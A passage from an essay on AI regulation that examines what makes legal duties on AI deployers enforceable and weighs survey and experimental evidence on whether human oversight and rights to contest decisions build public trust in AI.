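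Like Canada's directive, the memorandum binds government departments, not companies. Losing a system is a serious penalty for an agency that relies on it. However, the agency decides whether its AI is high-impact, and its own chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency reports waivers to the budget office and publishes a summary. A benefit claimant can't sue merely because the agency broke the memorandum, though they might argue that the decision was arbitrary or denied them due process. A president can also replace the memorandum without asking Congress, and this one replaced another that was barely a year old.

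### What makes a duty enforceable

These rules differ from the declarations of the OECD and the UN in five respects, and few of them have all five.

A duty has to specify who must carry it out, as Article 26 does for the bank. A principle such as "humans should remain in control" doesn't assign responsibility to anyone. Assigning it is harder when one company trains a model, a second builds a recruitment tool on it and a third uses the tool, because each can blame another. The UK committee's complaint about liability amounts to saying that the law places the duty on the wrong party.

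The duty also needs a testable standard. An inspector can quickly establish whether two officers separately confirmed a face match, or whether a bank kept its logs for six months. But people can argue over whether a clerk could "effectively" oversee a system until a standard or a court defines the word more precisely. Lawmakers shouldn't write only duties that are easy to check, since that would produce a lot of logs and signatures. They could require a result that regulators can measure, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

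Someone also has to check whether the duties are met, and that requires access. Michigan's auditor could examine the state's files, which is how the public learned how rarely the fraud findings survived an appeal. An authority that can read only what a company sends it will learn mostly about the company's paperwork. Staff matter as much as legal powers. Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk rules partly because EU countries had been slow to set up their authorities.

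To deter a breach, a sanction has to cost the company more than the breach saves. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover easily meets that test for a large bank, while South Korea's maximum fine doesn't, although an order to switch off a system might. The fine also has to be larger when breaches are less likely to be caught. If a breach saves a company €1 million and regulators find one breach in twenty, a fine below €20 million leaves the company better off on average.

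Finally, someone outside the supervising authority should be able to start a case, because supervisors have limited time and may be reluctant to confront a ministry or a large employer. The organisations that brought the SyRI case didn't need a regulator's permission. Colorado has given up this protection completely. The EU has kept part of it through collective actions and the GDPR, but dropped the directive that would have helped individuals prove their claims.

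The Dutch fine against Uber shows all five elements working together under an older law, the GDPR. The law made Uber the responsible company, and the regulator could establish that there had been no human review. Drivers had complained, and the regulator had the power to investigate and impose a heavy fine. Even so, the fine came eight years after the earliest incidents, and Uber is appealing.

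## Whether oversight and rights protection produce public trust

A regulator can fine Uber or order the bank to train its clerks, but it can't make drivers or borrowers trust either company. Governments that promise oversight to build public trust assume that people will notice the improvement and respond to it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that more trust is the right aim.

### Trusting the right people

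O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, argues that trust is valuable to those who give it only if they place it well. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff, who took their savings, while some parents distrusted the MMR vaccine and left their children exposed to measles. Raising everyone's trust would have helped the children but ruined more investors. In a talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she said that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life". She wants people to trust those who are trustworthy and no one else.

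To do that, people need evidence that a particular person or institution is honest, competent and reliable, and polls can't provide it. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, but someone who gave that answer might still have had good reason to distrust their own doctor. Similarly, if 80% of the bank's customers said they trusted its scoring system, the woman who wanted the car loan would learn nothing from that about how the system treats parental leave.

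O'Neill observes that institutions spent two or three decades strengthening accountability to increase trust, while polls generally showed trust declining. That doesn't prove accountability caused the decline, and she accepts that real malpractice explains some of it, but she also blames accountability systems whose reports outsiders can't use. A long impact assessment might improve how the welfare office behaves without giving the cleaner any way to judge it. In a lecture text hosted by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill points out that all guarantees are incomplete, so at some point people have to trust whoever does the checking.

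### Acceptable risk is a different standard

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) criticises the Commission's original proposal for the Act on similar grounds. The proposal equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk, and left much of the judgement about which risks were acceptable to developers, who want to sell their systems. The final Act still requires providers to reduce the remaining risks of a high-risk system to an acceptable level.

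Laux and his co-authors object that experts and citizens may disagree about what is acceptable. The software company might decide that wrongly refusing 2% of applicants is tolerable, but the loan applicant might disagree, especially if most of those wrongly refused had recently taken parental leave. They also argue that an institution has to keep demonstrating its trustworthiness, so a check before launch is not enough.

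People who trust regulators also tend to find technological risks acceptable, but research has not shown which attitude produces the other. If trust in regulators makes people accept the risks, the Act can reassure only those who already trust the bodies that enforce it. If a favourable view of the technology makes people trust regulators, AI's results will affect public trust more than the law does.

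*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* takes a more favourable view. Few people can examine a scoring system themselves, but they can rely on certification, with regulators checking that the certificates are accurate. This fits O'Neill's view that people in complex societies need indirect evidence. But a certificate helps only if untrustworthy systems fail to get one. Many providers assess their own high-risk systems, and Laux and colleagues warn that an outside assessor who depends on developers for repeat business may be too lenient.

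The Act is also vague about its intended result. Article 1 refers to promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, but *Beyond trustworthy AI* points out that the Act sets no explicit policy goal for human trust. There is therefore no target against which to measure changes in public trust.

### What people say would reassure them

The largest survey on the subject is by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a University of Melbourne study that the accounting firm KPMG helped to fund. They questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries through online panels, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Respondents then said whether they agreed that they "would be more willing to trust an AI system" if various safeguards were in place:

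| Safeguard | Agreed |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| A human can correct, override or challenge the output | 84% |
| Laws, regulations or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party vouches for the system | 74% |

British surveys show a similar pattern. In November 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed over 4,000 adults in Britain. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reports that 62% said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and 59% said the same of clear procedures for appealing to a human. In a second wave, the figure for laws rose to 72% of 3,513 UK residents, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). The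 fieldwork took place in November 2024, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* NatCen, a research organisation, used a randomly recruited panel, which generally represents the population better than a panel of volunteers. The wish for laws was widespread across political orientations.

Another British poll, *UK Compass*, reports that 85% want stronger laws to make AI safe and only 10% are confident in voluntary industry guidelines. The first question is easy to agree with, since few people would oppose making AI safe.

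These answers show that people want safeguards, but they are weaker evidence that safeguards would change anyone's trust. Respondents are predicting their own reactions, and the question presents the safeguards without drawbacks. They have little reason to say they would trust a system less because a person can correct it. Most of the scores in the Melbourne survey are also almost identical, which suggests a general liking for protection more than a judgement about each measure.

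Independent checking was the least popular safeguard, although 74% is still a large majority. Its lower ranking gives some reason to doubt that the public will reward real oversight, because an independent check is one of the few ways to find out whether the person who can "correct, override or challenge" the output ever does so.

### What happened to trust between 2022 and 2024

Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed 17 of the countries in 2022, so we can compare what people say they want with how their trust changed. The share who said that safeguards would make them more willing to trust AI rose from 72% to 80%, while average opinion on whether existing rules were adequate stayed the same. Employees' trust in AI at work fell meaningfully in ten of the 17 countries. In Brazil, it fell from 77% to 56%. Gillespie and colleagues think employees probably became more realistic after seeing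 AI tools make mistakes. If so, some of that decline would be an improvement on O'Neill's view.

New laws can't have reassured many people directly, because 83% of respondents in the 47 countries didn't know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. In the Czech Republic only 5% knew of one, although the EU's AI Act had entered into force a few months earlier. Most of the Act's duties had not yet begun, so the survey can't show how the Act will affect trust once they apply. But a Czech borrower who has never heard of Article 14 won't trust a bank for complying with it. The law could still increase her trust indirectly, by making systems better or by giving journalists something to report.

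Gillespie and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate which attitudes best predict trust. Institutional factors had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for worry about risks. The institutional factors combine two attitudes, a belief that current rules are sufficient and confidence that companies, governments and others will use AI in the public's interest. Part of the result is therefore that people who trust the organisations using AI also trust the AI, which does not prove that good regulation produces trust.

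The direction of influence is also uncertain, since people who already like AI may assume that the rules are good enough. Views also differed by income, with 69% of people on high incomes thinking existing regulation was sufficient, compared with 28% of those on low incomes. The mix of countries in each group may explain some of the gap, but rich and poor people within a country generally live under the same AI laws.

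### Experiments with human involvement

Experiments can separate cause from effect because researchers randomly assign who gets a human in the loop. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, recruited 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how American pupils had done in a maths test. Participants earned more for accurate predictions. They could choose a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person, and knew the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, and the other could adjust it.

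The group without control chose the model 66% of the time. The group that could adjust the model's answers chose it 73% of the time and was also more confident in the predictions, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41. But the adjustments slightly increased the average error in predicting a pupil's rank, from 17.4 percentiles to 18.0. Participants were also less likely to change the least accurate quarter of recommendations (60%) than the others (64%).

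Participants in Sele and Chugunova's study changed most of the predictions they saw, so they weren't rubber-stamping. Their involvement made the model slightly more popular but reduced the accuracy of its predictions slightly. However, the study measured the overseers' reactions, and people affected by the decisions, such as borrowers who never meet the overseer, may feel differently.

Other experiments put people closer to her position:

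- Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial fairness?*, found that people considered a police decision less fair and less appropriate when an algorithm made it than when an officer did.
- In *Humans versus machines*, respondents accepted decisions by a person and an algorithm together as readily as decisions by a person alone. They were less accepting of decisions by an algorithm alone.
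- Yalcin and colleagues, whose 2022 experiment Laux and colleagues review, found that Americans trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones and were less willing to take a case to an algorithmic judge, even though they recognised that it might be quicker and cheaper.
- Aoki (2021), also in that review, asked people in Japan about plans for nursing care. More of them preferred a plan made with AI's help to one made without it if they had an assurance that a human was still in the decision loop.

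Most of these studies compare some human involvement with none, and they suggest that people dislike being left entirely to a machine. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), an experiment on loan approvals, complicates that conclusion. It showed 267 people versions of the process that varied in whether applicants got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the system and whether applicants could contest the decision. People thought the procedure fairer if applicants could contest the decision, but there was no evidence that human oversight made a difference, as *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) notes.

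A study of this size could easily miss a small effect, and perceived fairness isn't the same as trust. Still, it makes sense that a borrower would value a right she can use more than the presence of a clerk she can't see. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes the related argument that people accept decisions when they can question them, get an impartial second look within a set time, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense. On that view, whether the borrower accepts a decision depends less on how conscientious the clerk is than on what happens when she complains.

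Whether people like the outcome also matters. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), researchers randomly told participants that an algorithm had passed or failed them. Participants rated the algorithm as fairer when it passed them, and this affected their ratings more than learning that it was badly biased against particular groups. A bank that approved nearly everyone might therefore earn a lot of trust without any oversight.

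Public preferences can conflict with rights. In another study that Laux and colleagues review, Kennedy and colleagues found that respondents were more troubled when an algorithm for predicting reoffending missed a future offender than when it flagged someone who would not reoffend. Many criminal justice systems treat the second error as worse. A government that designed such a tool to maximise trust might therefore flag more people who would not reoffend.

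These results are hard to combine into a single estimate. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a review of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, many of which defined trust incompletely or not at all. Another review, of 58 studies of perceived fairness, found that nearly all the data came from Western democracies. None of the nine empirical studies that Laux and colleagues examined most closely had participants from the EU, even though EU law relies heavily on the idea of trustworthy AI.

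### Whether token oversight works as well as real oversight

None of the experiments above directly compares public trust in a conscientious reviewer with trust in a token one. But in several of them, the human involvement was only described to participants. Aoki's respondents read an assurance that a human was in the loop and had no way to check it. If the assurance raised trust, it would presumably have done so whether or not the human did anything.

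Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), whose work Sele and Chugunova build on, come closer to a direct test. They let people choose whether to use an imperfect algorithm for forecasts. Many more chose it if they could modify its answers, even only slightly, and allowing larger changes made little further difference. People seemed to want some control but to care little about the amount. Again, they were using the algorithm themselves, so the result may not carry over to people affected by someone else's decision.

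Laux and colleagues conclude that ineffective oversight could raise trust, at least in the short run. Suppose a clerk at one bank spends ten minutes reviewing each refusal, and a clerk at another spends ten seconds. Both banks can truthfully write in the refusal letter that a member of staff reviewed the application. If customers' trust responds to that sentence, both banks gain the same amount of trust, although the first spends 60 times as long on each review.

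If governments judge oversight by how much trust it produces, they reward the appearance of oversight. A minister who wanted better poll results could advertise the human in the loop without changing the clerk's working conditions. Green's warning that oversight can give false reassurance would then apply to the public as well as to officials.

The incentive has limits. If the loan experiment is right that oversight has little effect on perceived fairness, the second bank gains less from its sentence than it hopes. A right to contest decisions is harder to fake, because people who use it find out whether anyone listens. People may also discover the truth, as many did in the Dutch and Australian benefits scandals, and trust the institution less than if it had promised nothing. But the discovery can take years, and the manager who saved the money may have left by then.

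Honesty can also reduce trust. Laux and colleagues cite research for the British government suggesting that public engagement could have this effect if it dwells on too many hypothetical risks. A welfare office that tells claimants its system sometimes misreads late wages may worry them more than one that tells them nothing. But a claimant who is paid late would be better off with the warning, because he would know to send his payslips.

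TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find* describes a consultation on Magic Notes, an AI tool for social care. Support rose as people came to understand how the tool worked and how reviews took place. Because they learned about both, the consultation can't show how much the reviews contributed.

### People who use AI without trusting it

The EU wanted public trust partly to increase the use of AI. In 2020 the Commission called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". Yet in the Melbourne survey 66% of people used AI regularly, while only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries with earlier data, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67% in two years, while their average trust in it fell slightly.

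Distrust wasn't a leading reason for not using AI at work. Among employees who never used it there, 58% said it wasn't helpful, required or used in their job, and only 12% said they didn't trust it. The share citing distrust was higher in some rich countries, including the United States and Australia, at between 15% and 20%.

Some people may trust AI more than they admit. Two-thirds of employees who used it at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Others may find AI useful but think it is bad for society. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* reports that even people who have had good experiences with it worry about its wider effects.

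Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can ignore the answer, but a loan applicant doesn't choose the software a bank uses to score them, and a housing benefit claimant can't take their claim to another welfare office. High use of AI is therefore poor evidence that people accept its decisions about them. It does show that companies can sell a lot of AI without first winning the public's trust, so they can't be relied on to provide oversight just to attract customers.

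Differences between countries also weaken the idea that AI law produces trust. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. India had no general AI law at the time of the survey, but 73% of Indians thought regulation and safeguards were adequate. In Finland, where the EU's AI Act had entered into force, 23% did.

Gillespie and colleagues suggest in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025) that people in emerging economies may trust AI more because they stand to gain more from it. Confidence in government may also contribute, since it was high in India, China, Norway and Singapore. Online panels also miss people without internet access, who are a larger share of the population in India than in Finland. The law may contribute in some places. China had several binding rules on AI, and 49% of people there knew of some law or policy,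 the highest figure in the survey. But a statute on human oversight does not explain India's high level of trust.

### Which "conditions" the evidence supports

Oversight and rights protection aren't necessary for people to trust AI. Many trust it without knowing of any rule that protects them, and most participants in the Swiss experiment preferred the model even when nobody could correct it. There is little evidence that the two are sufficient either, since people also respond to the benefits they expect, the outcome they get and the institution behind the system. Researchers could test sufficiency more fairly by surveying people in EU countries and similar non-EU countries before and after December 2027, when the EU's high-risk rules start to apply.

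The evidence indicates that human involvement often makes people somewhat more willing to accept AI, and that a right to contest decisions can make the process seem fairer. These effects do not show that oversight and rights protection are conditions for public trust. They make more sense as conditions for deserving trust, which polls cannot test. Testing that requires evidence of how many errors human reviewers catch, how many they add, and whether people who complain get their cases corrected.

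Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, likewise argues that it matters whether organisations design and maintain AI systems to warrant trust, as well as whether people trust them. The bank could help customers judge whether its system warrants trust by publishing how many planted errors its clerks caught and how many refusals it reversed after complaints, and by letting an outsider verify the figures. Bad figures would probably, and justifiably, lower customers' trust in the bank.
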